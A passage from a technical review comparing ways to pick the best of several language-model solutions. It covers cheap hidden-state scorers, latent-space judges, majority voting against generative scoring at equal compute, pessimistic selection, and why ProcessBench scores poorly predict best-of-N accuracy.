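The absolute numbers look too high. At the usual estimate of two FLOPs per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model would have to write about 70,000 tokens per solution to use one exaFLOP on 100 solutions, far more than Llama 3.3 normally writes. If all the figures are off by the same factor, the percentages are still correct.

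A bigger question is how accurate the distilled model would be on other problems. For each problem set, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained it on 80% of the problems and tested it on the remaining fifth, which for MATH-500 is only 100 problems. Its accuracy fell sharply with less training data. When trained on a fifth of the problems, it scored 83.9% on MATH-500, barely above majority voting, and 52.7% on GPQA Diamond. When trained on a twentieth, it scored below majority voting on both.

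A developer would therefore have to run all 33 scorers on hundreds of similar problems before the small model became useful. This can still be worthwhile for a company that answers many thousands of similar questions, since it has to do this only once. The experiments don't establish that a 400-million-parameter model would be enough for a varied stream of questions.

### Writing out reasoning only when the model is uncertain

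Another way to save is to keep the expensive method for cases that need it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use the generator's agreement with itself to decide. Their system, E-GRM, works as follows:

1. The model answers the problem five times, without step-by-step reasoning.
2. If at least four of the five answers agree, the system returns that answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, the model writes several solutions with full reasoning.
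4. A small discriminative reward model scores these solutions, and the system returns the best one.

About 58% of MATH problems passed the agreement test. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model when Xue and colleagues removed either part of the system.

| Version | Accuracy on MATH | FLOPs (trillions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Full reasoning on every problem | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
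| Majority voting instead of the scorer | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither part | 69.1 | 23.7 | 3.6 |

Skipping the reasoning on easy problems saved 33% of the FLOPs and 35% of the time, and accuracy rose by about three points. Xue and colleagues suggest that unnecessary reasoning gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The paper's text reports larger savings, 49% of the FLOPs and 62% of the time, but the table doesn't support them. The 49% is how much the FLOPs increase, from 15.7 to 23.4 trillion, when every problem gets full reasoning, rather than how much skipping saves.

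The accuracy figures also warrant caution. The paper reports 78.4% on MATH for both the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions, and the same 78.4% on a separate set of 500 problems in arithmetic, logic and science. The main text does not make clear whether the MATH figure measures correct answers or correct judgements of other models' answers.

A model can give the same wrong answer five times, and E-GRM would then return that answer without writing out the reasoning that might expose the mistake. How much computation the method saves also depends on how many problems are easy. If only one problem in ten passed the agreement test, the system would use nearly as much computation as one that always reasons.

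### Judging without writing words

A generative reward model spends most of its running time writing its assessment one token at a time. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shortens this process by replacing the words with a smaller number of vectors. Its model, LatentGRM, uses a list of criteria to pick the better of two responses to a request.

When a language model writes normally, the software picks one token at each step and feeds the vector that represents it back into the model. LatentGRM instead averages the vectors of the most probable tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds back the mixture. If "correct" had a probability of 0.6 and "mostly" had 0.4, the next input would be 0.6 times the first word's vector plus 0.4 times the second's. The model learns to make each mixture stand for about eight tokens of a written assessment.

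Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder compresses written assessments into these mixtures, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the rest of the assessment and the verdict from them. In the second, the decoder learns to produce the mixtures itself and then give a verdict. Yuan and colleagues divided the assessments at the ends of sentences and clauses where they could. With five votes per comparison, this raised the average score on four tests by 1.8 points compared with cutting at fixed intervals.

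The main experiment was well controlled because LatentGRM and a standard judge, which writes out its assessments, both started from Qwen3-8B and trained on the same examples. With five votes each, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% across eight tests and the written judge 68.1%. In the four tests where Yuan and colleagues measured efficiency, LatentGRM's reasoning was about nine times shorter and its total judging time 6.1 to 7.0 times shorter. Judging time fell by less than reasoning length, presumably because both judges still have to read the request and the responses.

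Almost all of LatentGRM's lead came from one test, Focus, where it scored 6.4 points higher. On the other seven tests, both judges averaged 66.3%. The method thus seems to match the accuracy of written judging but not improve on it.

All eight tests measure preferences between responses to general requests and instructions, and none includes mathematics problems. Checking a proof or a calculation may depend more on exact intermediate results, which a mixture of token vectors could blur. Nobody can read the assessment as the model produces it, either. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model that developers can run afterwards to turn the vectors back into text and examine a decision.

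### Dropping weak candidates early

All of these methods except E-GRM score solutions only after the generator has finished them. If a scorer can recognise a poor solution partway through, the system can stop writing it and save compute on generation, which usually uses more compute than an efficient scorer does. Suppose a generator would write 64 solutions of 10,000 tokens each. If the system scores them after 2,500 tokens and drops the worse half, it writes 400,000 tokens instead of 640,000, or 37.5% fewer.

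Hidden-state scorers suit this purpose because they can produce a score at any point without rereading the text. The small network in *Hidden States as Early Signals* scores each step this way. Li and Zhu also describe ReProbe, whose small networks combine the hidden states of every token into a score for each step, which a search can use as it runs.

A process reward model that reads the text can do the same job but requires more compute. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used one in a tree search, which helped a 1-billion-parameter generator but sometimes lowered accuracy with larger generators.

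The system may drop a correct solution before it is finished. Li and Zhu's results suggest that this risk is greater for generators that think at length. When HSRM read the whole text of such a generator, its within-problem AUROC was 0.67, so a correct solution would outscore a wrong one only two times in three. A scorer that has seen a quarter of the text would probably do worse. A mistake early in the private reasoning is also weaker evidence against a solution than a mistake in its final version, because the generator may still correct it. Dropping only the lowest-scoring solutions would reduce both the risk and the saving. If the system in the example dropped the bottom eighth instead of the bottom half, it would save about 9% of the tokens.

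### What the savings depend on

SWIFT, HSRM and early dropping from hidden states all require access to the generator's internals. Companies that run their own models have this access, as does anyone who uses an open model. Customers of a commercial model normally receive only text. Some companies also provide token probabilities or logits, which SWIFT's logit version could use, though with lower accuracy.

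These scorers also need separate training for each generator. SWIFT has two weights for each number in the generator's hidden states, and the number in the same position means something different in another model. Training the scorer takes little computation, but someone has to generate the solutions and check their answers. SWIFT used 48,000 solutions for each combination of generator and problem set. HSRM used 32,000 for each generator on GSM8K but also worked with fewer. With Qwen3-1.7B and eight candidates, its accuracy was 83.4% after training on 25 problems and 86.2% after training on 500. A developer who releases a new version of a generator would have to collect new solutions and train the scorer again.

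The choice of baselines also makes some results look stronger. Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six reward models, several of them built for general preferences, and some of these became less accurate as the number of candidates grew. One of the six, Math-Shepherd, was built for mathematics, but it does far worse on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Guo and colleagues left out. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the Qwen model did better on the harder problems.

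Neither paper reports majority voting, which takes less compute than either scorer. Results in other papers suggest it would have been competitive. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, voting over 64 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 63.2% on MATH-500, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 69.0% for the same generator and problem set with 100 solutions. SWIFT reached 62.6% with 64 solutions from that generator on a different sample of MATH problems. The comparison is rough because the samples and settings differ, but SWIFT may be no more accurate than a simple vote when used for best-of-N. Its scores might be more useful in weighted voting.

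There is therefore better evidence that cheap scoring can replace expensive scoring than that it beats having no scorer. The table compares each method with the more expensive scorer or procedure it would replace. SWIFT's saving is an estimate based on the number of parameters.

| Method | Replaces | Cost saved | Accuracy, cheap against costly (%) | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, by Guo and colleagues | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Over 99.99% of scoring FLOPs | 57.5 against 52.9 | MATH, three generators of 3 to 8 billion parameters, 4 to 64 candidates |
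| HSRM, by Li and Zhu | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | About 99.999% of scoring FLOPs | About equal on GSM8K with larger generators, lower on AIME | Four Qwen3 generators, 8 candidates |
| Distilled Weaver, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 33 scorers | 99.97% of scoring FLOPs, 97% including generation | 86.0 against 87.7 | Four problem sets, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, 100 candidates |
| E-GRM, by Xue and colleagues | Full reasoning on every problem | 33% of FLOPs, 35% of time | 78.4 against 75.2 | MATH, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
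| LatentGRM, by Yuan and colleagues | A written judge of the same size | 84% to 86% of judging time | 69.0 against 68.1 | Eight preference tests without mathematics, Qwen3-8B, five votes |

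## The case for sampling more solutions instead of scoring them carefully

The tests of SWIFT and HSRM left out majority voting. Studies that include it usually give voting and the reward model the same number of solutions. This favors the reward model, because it uses extra computation to score them. Supporters of sampling more solutions argue that a fair comparison would give voting as much computation as generating and scoring use together.

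### Comparing voting and scoring at equal cost

Singhi and colleagues made this comparison for generative reward models. In their setup, the same language model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writes both the solutions and the assessments. If an assessment is λ times as long as a solution, then writing S solutions and V assessments of each costs

C = S(1 + λV),

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. Voting needs no assessments, so V is zero and the cost is S. A system that writes 16 solutions and 32 assessments of each, with λ = 2, costs 16 × (1 + 64) = 1,040 units. The same compute would pay for a vote over 1,040 solutions.

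Scoring usually beats voting when both use the same number of solutions, but counting the compute used for assessments reverses that result. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, best-of-N with 32 assessments per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Each assessed solution takes as much compute as 65 unassessed ones, however, so best-of-N still used 16 times as much compute. Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations, with up to 256 solutions and 32 assessments of each. Generative scoring first matched voting at 8 times the compute, and it took 128 times the compute to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%.

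The pattern was the same for other generators and problem sets. The two smaller models in the table were fine-tuned on GPT-4o's assessments, while the two larger ones were only instructed to check the solution.

| Generator and scorer | Problems | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the compute |
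| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double, at 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | Not given | 2.5%, at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

The gains in the last column are based on few problems. Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA Diamond, so a gain of 3.8% on MATH is at most five problems and a gain of 2.5% on GPQA is fewer than two. The multiples of compute needed to match voting are more informative because they support the same conclusion for every model.

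Generative scoring helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, its accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms (a rise from 40% to 52% would be a 30% gain). The near-doubling on AIME 2024 fits this pattern, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves so few AIME problems that a few more correct answers would double its score.

The experiments also show how to divide additional compute between solutions and assessments. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, where C is the total compute, and the best number of assessments per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many assessments of each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for the Qwen model, and 0.69 and 0.43 for the 70-billion-parameter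 Llama model. So even a developer who uses written assessments should increase the number of solutions faster than the number of assessments per solution.

Extra assessments can also do harm. *Beyond the Answer Key* reports that voting over repeated assessments helps only when a model's errors are random, because a model that consistently applies the wrong rule will repeat its mistake. In one of its tests, on altered solutions, voting lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 76% to 32%.

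Some choices in the study by Singhi and colleagues worked against scoring. They always used best-of-N, which can pick a wrong answer if a single solution is overrated, and didn't try combining the assessments with a vote. They also set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, though actual assessments may have been shorter. However, the formula favors scoring by leaving out the compute that a reward model uses to read each solution before it starts writing.

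### Adding a quick score to the vote

The small, 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative reward model that Montgomery and colleagues tested adds only 2% to the compute needed to generate 32 solutions, whereas having Heimdall write one assessment of each adds over 150%. That 2% is enough to generate about two thirds of one more solution, so a vote given the same total compute would gain less than one solution. Comparing the two methods at 32 solutions each is therefore already nearly fair.

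The table shows answer accuracy when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generates 32 solutions per problem and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores them. LiveBench Math is another set of math problems.

| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
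| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic selection | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-32 did worse than plain voting on all three mathematics sets, by almost six points on AIME 2025. Using the same scores only to weight the votes did better than plain voting. The gains were small, from 0.5 to 2.5 points, and 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem. Still, both rules that combine scores with votes beat plain voting on all four sets, with almost no extra compute.

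These results mostly support sampling more solutions over scoring them carefully. On AIME 2025, pessimistic selection gained 17.2 points over a single solution. Voting accounts for 14.7 of those points and the reward model for the other 2.5.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic selection, also called pessimistic verification, comes from Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, who built the generative reward model of that name. They treat the choice among answers like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each distinct answer is a machine, and each assessment of a solution that ends in that answer is one pull, which pays 1 if the assessment is favorable and 0 if it isn't. A machine that has paid out on its only pull has a perfect average, but a cautious player would trust one that has paid out on 45 of 50 pulls. The penalty for thin support therefore depends on the number of assessments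 as well as the number of solutions, and the rule picks the answer with the largest

r(a) − α ln(NM) / (n(a)M + 1),

where r(a) is the average assessment of the solutions behind answer a, n(a) is how many solutions gave that answer, N is the total number of solutions and M is the number of assessments of each. A discriminative reward model gives one score per solution, so M is 1 and the formula becomes the simpler one that Montgomery and colleagues used.

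With 32 solutions, one score each and α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that only one solution supports and 0.08 for an answer that 20 solutions support. If scores run from 0 to 1, the lone answer can win only when its score is at least 0.79 higher, so a large majority rarely loses. Shi and Jin trusted their scorer more and set α to 0.1. With 256 solutions and 64 scores each, a lone answer then loses only 0.015, so a clearly higher score is enough for it to win.

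Shi and Jin tested Heimdall on AIME 2025, also with solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A single solution was right 54.2% of the time. Pessimistic selection reached 70.0% with 16 times the compute of a single solution, and 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 assessments of each. Voting levelled off at 70%. Because correct solutions tend to be shorter, Shi and Jin also tried dividing each answer's votes by the average length of its solutions. This helped when there were few solutions, but it also levelled off at 70%.

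The gain of 13 points over voting is large, but a system that writes 64 assessments of each of 256 solutions generates 16,640 texts for every problem, counting the solutions. Shi and Jin also found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of assessments as the compute budget rises, because correct answers to a hard problem may appear only rarely.

### The budget at which written assessments win

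Montgomery and colleagues compared Heimdall with their small discriminative model at equal total compute, combining each with voting. When Heimdall wrote one assessment per solution, the small model gave better answers for every number of solutions tested, up to 128. Heimdall did best with two assessments per solution, but the small model still gave better answers when total compute was below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one H100 processor.

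Their compute figures help explain where this threshold lies. A budget of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs is enough for about 34 solutions with quick scores, or eight to nine solutions with two written assessments each. At 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, where the small model led by 6.1 points, the budget allows about eight solutions with quick scores or two with written assessments. Heimdall seems to do worse at small budgets mainly because it has too few candidates to choose from.

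The abstract reports accuracy up to 15.3% higher than generative scoring on AIME 2025, but that lead occurs at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, Heimdall needs about that long for two solutions with two assessments each. At 15.7 minutes, roughly enough for four solutions, the lead is 2.8%. The threshold would also change with a smaller generative model, shorter assessments or harder problems.

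### Using the scores before the vote

Weighted voting can't help if the generator hardly ever writes a correct solution. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use scores while the generator is still writing, then take an ordinary vote. The method builds each solution one step at a time:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. A process reward model estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a second model estimates the probability Q that a solution continued from there will reach the right answer.
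3. The system accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α. Otherwise the generator proposes another.
4. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five proposals at random, with better odds for those with higher scores.

The second estimate, Q, matters because a correct step can be useless. Suppose two proposals both have V = 0.9, but one restates the problem and has Q = 0.4, while the other makes progress and has Q = 0.8. With α = 1, the system accepts them with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.72. With α = 5, the probabilities fall to about 0.006 and 0.19. The useful step is then 32 times as likely to pass as the restatement, but the generator has to write more proposals because fewer are accepted.

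Beam search, an older method, always keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of mistake, all the solutions it keeps may share that mistake. Choosing at random keeps the solutions more varied, and a vote among them only helps if they vary.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on MATH, OlympiadBench and sets of science, common-sense and logic questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a version of it retrained to estimate Q. Compute is measured in trillions of FLOPs per MATH problem.

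| Method | Solutions | Accuracy on MATH | Average over five sets | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 5 | 75.2 | 53.0 | 9.1 |
| Majority voting | 25 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 44.6 |
| Weighted voting | 5 | 78.0 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Weighted voting | 25 | 80.5 | 59.4 | 253.1 |
| Beam search using Q, then majority voting | 5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 216.5 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 5 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 290.2 |

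The new method had the highest average, 3.7 points above weighted voting over 25 solutions, for about 15% more compute. Plain voting over 25 solutions used less than a sixth of the new method's compute. The same compute would allow a plain vote over about 160 solutions, but the main comparison stops at 25. Going from 5 to 25 votes added 3.2 points on average, so a larger vote would probably close some of the seven-point gap between plain voting and the new method, though perhaps not much if the gains from adding votes level off.

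Here the reward model is larger than the generator, so scoring five solutions takes more compute than generating 20 extra ones. At nearly equal compute, weighted voting over 5 solutions beat plain voting over 25 on MATH, which is in-domain for the reward model, but did worse on average across the five test sets.

### Scoring or sampling only when needed

Majority voting normally samples the same number of solutions for every problem. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) starts with two. An 8-billion-parameter generative reward model, trained with reinforcement learning, evaluates both together and scores each from 0 to 10. If it classifies both as wrong, the generator produces more solutions until the reward model accepts one or the system reaches its limit.

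Retrying until the reward model accepted a solution gave higher accuracy than voting when the limit on the number of solutions was low, and about the same accuracy with fewer tokens when the limit was high. On AIME 2025 with solutions from Qwen3-32B, it answered 77% of problems correctly with three quarters of the tokens that voting used. The reward model can also reject two solutions that share the same wrong answer, which E-GRM's agreement test would accept. Retrying makes the user wait longer on hard problems, because each new solution is generated only after the reward model has rejected the earlier ones.

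Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, used extra compute only when solutions disagreed. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters generated four solutions per problem. If the answers differed, gpt-oss-120b compared the candidates without seeing how many votes each had, then either picked one or kept the majority answer. Half of the problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench (a set of engineering entrance exam questions), and the other half were altered versions of them.

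| Problem set | Majority voting | With gpt-oss-120b as judge | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5 | 94.1 | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 49% |
| JEEBench | 24.0 | 36.7 | 69% |

Agrawal and colleagues didn't test a larger vote that used as many tokens as the judged setup, but their figures allow an estimate. The judge's extra tokens would be enough to generate one to three more solutions. The fourth solution added only 0.6 to 1.4 points to the vote, and each further one should add less. The larger vote would therefore gain at most about three points, well short of the 5.6 to 12.7 points that the judge added. Comparing token counts is reasonable because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, about as many as the generators use.

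The result supports scoring less than it appears to. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't test how well gpt-oss-120b answers the problems by itself. If it solves more of them than the small generators can, the fair comparison is with a vote over its own solutions. When the small generators judged their own work in a structured version of the test, accuracy fell by two to three points on every set.

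### When a score should overrule a vote

The failure of self-checking follows from how much information a vote already contains. Agrawal and colleagues found that on GSM8K an answer with three of four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, which is odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time, or odds of 0.107 to 1. To make the lone answer the better bet, a favorable verdict has to multiply its odds by more than 3.5 / 0.107, or about 32. Put generally, a scorer should overrule the vote only if

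P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong) > odds of the majority answer / odds of the minority answer.

A scorer that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones has an acceptance ratio of 8, which is too low to overturn a three-to-one vote on these problems. Any ratio above 1 is enough to break a two-to-two tie. When the small generators checked their own solutions, the ratio was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 47.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH-500. The ratio needed to overturn a majority is lower on harder problem sets, where the majority is less reliable.

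### What voting cannot do

Voting fails when only a few solutions reach the correct answer. In Shi and Jin's largest test on AIME 2025, four of the 30 problems had exactly one correct solution among 256. Heimdall identified the correct solution for one of these problems, while voting would have failed on all four. The three that Heimdall missed required spatial reasoning. Voting accuracy also levels off as the vote converges on the generator's most common answer, at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. Past that point, a developer with spare compute has little reason to sample more solutions for voting, and the large compute multiples that Singhi and colleagues report for generative scoring matter less.

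Voting also requires a program to be able to tell whether two answers match. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a way around this for computer code, called functional majority voting, which runs each candidate program on the same inputs and counts how often its outputs agree with those of the other programs. Two programs can then count as agreeing even if their code is entirely different.

Proofs have no outputs to compare in a vote, and two valid proofs of a theorem may take entirely different routes. A system can still vote on whether each proof is valid, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives evidence that other ways of checking work better. It compares 16 votes by gpt-oss-120b with OSVerify, which splits the checking between a proposer and a validator. When each method could reject at most 5% of valid proofs, voting caught 38% of invalid solutions to Putnam competition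 problems and OSVerify caught 70%. OSVerify also did better at every matched token budget. Heimdall, which was trained only on problems with final answers, judged nine of ten olympiad proofs correctly, but eight of the ten were invalid, so rejecting every proof would have been correct eight times.

On other open tasks, it may be possible to check only parts of an answer. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about medical images. Their method breaks the candidate answers into shared claims, such as which part of the body a scan shows, and uses a limited checking budget on the claims most likely to change which answer is chosen. One check can raise the scores of the candidates that make a claim and lower the scores of those that deny it. With 16 candidates from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and checks by the larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, the method beat majority voting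 by only 0.26 to 0.58 points on four sets of questions.

On one of these sets, MedXpertQA-MM, voting got 1,333 of 2,000 questions wrong. For 706 of them, no candidate was correct, so no scorer could have helped. The other 627 had at least one correct candidate, but the method's net gain was only eight questions. Some of those correct candidates were probably lucky guesses, since each question has five options and the generator had 16 tries, but the result still shows that a scorer may not recover the correct answers that voting misses.

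Written assessments may also come to need less compute. If they were a quarter as long as solutions instead of twice as long, 16 solutions with 32 assessments each would take as much compute as 144 votes, down from 1,040. LatentGRM shortened reasoning ninefold, which suggests that such savings are possible, though it wasn't tested on mathematics. Better assessments also reduce the number needed. Singhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scorer let it match the version without fine-tuning while using up to 16 times less compute.

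Running assessments in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the FLOPs unchanged. Based on timings from Montgomery and colleagues, generating 32 solutions and assessing each twice with Heimdall takes about 81 minutes on one processor. With a separate processor for each solution, it would take roughly 14 minutes. Voting would also be faster with the extra processors, taking less than five minutes.

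## Whether a better benchmark score means more correct answers

In experiments, a reward model's benchmark score is sometimes strongly linked to how many correct solutions it picks and sometimes almost unrelated. A developer who wants to switch to a cheaper reward model can compare it with the current one on a benchmark such as ProcessBench. This takes much less work than generating solutions to thousands of new problems and checking how many correct ones each model picks, but equal scores don't guarantee that the cheaper model will pick as many. Supporters of careful scoring rely on the same link when they expect a reward model that finds more mistakes to pick more correct solutions.

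### The Qwen team's mismatch

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) came across the problem while building Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained process reward models on four sets of step labels. Two sets came from the Monte Carlo method, which labels a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. The third came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step of the solutions. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels.

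All four reward models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which also generated eight candidate solutions for each test problem. The system returned the candidate whose step scores had the highest product. The best-of-8 column shows average answer accuracy over seven test sets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GaoKao 2023, College Math and the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
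|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority voting, no reward model | – | 66.2 | – |
| Ceiling (pass@8) | – | 74.7 | – |

Of four reward models tested on ProcessBench, the one trained on human labels scored ten points higher than the next best, even though it had the fewest training examples. When the models were used to pick one of eight answers (best-of-8), it did worse than the model trained on Monte Carlo labels for Qwen's data, and all four did worse than majority voting.

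The one-point gap in average accuracy between human and Monte Carlo labels is weak evidence of a reversal. The average counts all seven sets equally, and about two thirds of the gap comes from Minerva Math, which has only 272 problems. The Monte Carlo model answered 13 more of them correctly. On OlympiadBench, the model with human labels was slightly ahead. It is safer to conclude that a 16-point lead on ProcessBench brought no gain in answer accuracy than that it caused a loss.

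The mismatch is larger between the two 72-billion-parameter reward models in the next table, which uses the same candidates.

| Reward model | Type | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Process | 64.2 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process | 64.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Outcome | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process | 69.3 | 78.3 |

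The outcome reward model scored half as high on ProcessBench as the process reward model of the same size, but it was only 0.4 points behind in best-of-8. ProcessBench doesn't suit an outcome reward model, which is meant to score complete solutions. To test the model on ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues cut each solution off after every step and had the model score each fragment.

In a further test with 64 candidates and six problem sets, the outcome model scored 60.5%, the process reward model 59.2%, and voting 56.3%. The outcome model's lead depends on four of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. On the other five sets, the process reward model averaged about one percentage point higher.

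ProcessBench can still pick out a reward model that is far better than the rest, but it is a poor guide to how the others rank. For the eleven process reward models in the paper's main comparison, the published figures give a correlation of 0.84 between ProcessBench and best-of-8 scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The two released Qwen models lead on both measures and account for most of this correlation. Among the other nine models, it is only 0.33.

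Accuracy also depends on how a system uses a model's judgements. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, scores 71.5 on ProcessBench. When it judged every step and the system picked the solution with the largest share of correct steps, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3%, lower than with voting. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when the model instead compared the same solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. Step-by-step scoring probably left many solutions tied with every step marked correct, whereas a comparison always produces a winner.

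### Why finding mistakes and picking answers differ

Zhang and colleagues give three causes for the mismatch. One is that generators often reach the right answer through a flawed step, especially on hard problems. Best-of-N counts choosing such a solution as a success, while ProcessBench counts accepting it as a failure. Suppose only one of eight candidates has the right answer, and it got there through two mistakes that cancel out. A reward model that detects the mistakes gives that solution a low score, so the system returns a wrong answer, whereas a reward model that misses them might pick the solution with the right answer.

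Another cause is that many reward models accept solutions with these flaws. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right final answer and a wrong step. Math-Shepherd detected the mistake in about 14% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human labels detected it in about a third. Accepting flawed solutions can raise a reward model's best-of-N result even if the model has no skill at checking steps. But a good result doesn't require this. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B detected the mistake in about two thirds of these solutions, more than any other process reward model in the study, and also had the highest answer accuracy in best-of-8.

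The remaining cause is that some process reward models in effect score the final answer. Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, which learns its step scores from labels on whole solutions, each gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer. The lowest score has the most influence on a solution's overall score, whether that is the minimum or the product of its step scores, so these models often rank solutions by their answers, as an outcome reward model would.

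Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning process reward models only for best-of-N. The training labels could also explain it. A model trained to predict whether a solution will succeed has the most evidence at the end, so its score for a failing solution may well be lowest there.

### Consensus filtering

The Qwen team combined the Monte Carlo method with the language model's judgements to get better labels without more human work. Their method, consensus filtering, keeps a solution for training only if both methods put the first mistake at the same step. In the earlier kennel example, the solution added 15 and 6 incorrectly in step 3, but one lucky continuation still reached the right answer, so the Monte Carlo method puts the first mistake at step 4. A judge that redoes the sum would put it at step 3, so the filter would discard the solution.

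About 40% of the 860,000 examples passed the filter. A reward model trained on them scored much higher on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same as one trained on all the judge's labels, but best-of-8 accuracy barely changed.

The team also tested ways to turn the success rate of eight continuations into a label. After filtering, right-or-wrong labels worked much better than the success rate itself. The most lenient threshold, which marks a step as wrong only if all eight continuations fail, worked best.

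The released Qwen models used filtered training data. Compared with the unfiltered Monte Carlo model in the first table, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 33 points higher on ProcessBench but only 1.7 points higher in best-of-8, which was enough to beat voting.

### The labels affect how to combine step scores

Best-of-N results also depend on how the system combines step scores into one. With Monte Carlo labels, each step's score estimates the whole solution's chance of success, so multiplying the scores counts much of the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last step's score when the labels come from Monte Carlo estimation, and the product or minimum of the scores when they come from humans or a judge.

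Their full results only partly support this. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the candidates, a Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data did best with the last score, reaching 65.4% compared with 64.3% for the product. But RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which also uses Monte Carlo labels, did better with the product (64.9%) than with the last score (63.1%). When the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct generated the candidates, the last score had no clear advantage for any of the Monte Carlo models.

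The choice of rule changed the average by up to 4.1 points, for one version of EurusPRM. That is four times the gap between human and Monte Carlo labels in the first table. A comparison that uses the same rule for every reward model can therefore favor one of them by accident.

### A benchmark that predicts best-of-N

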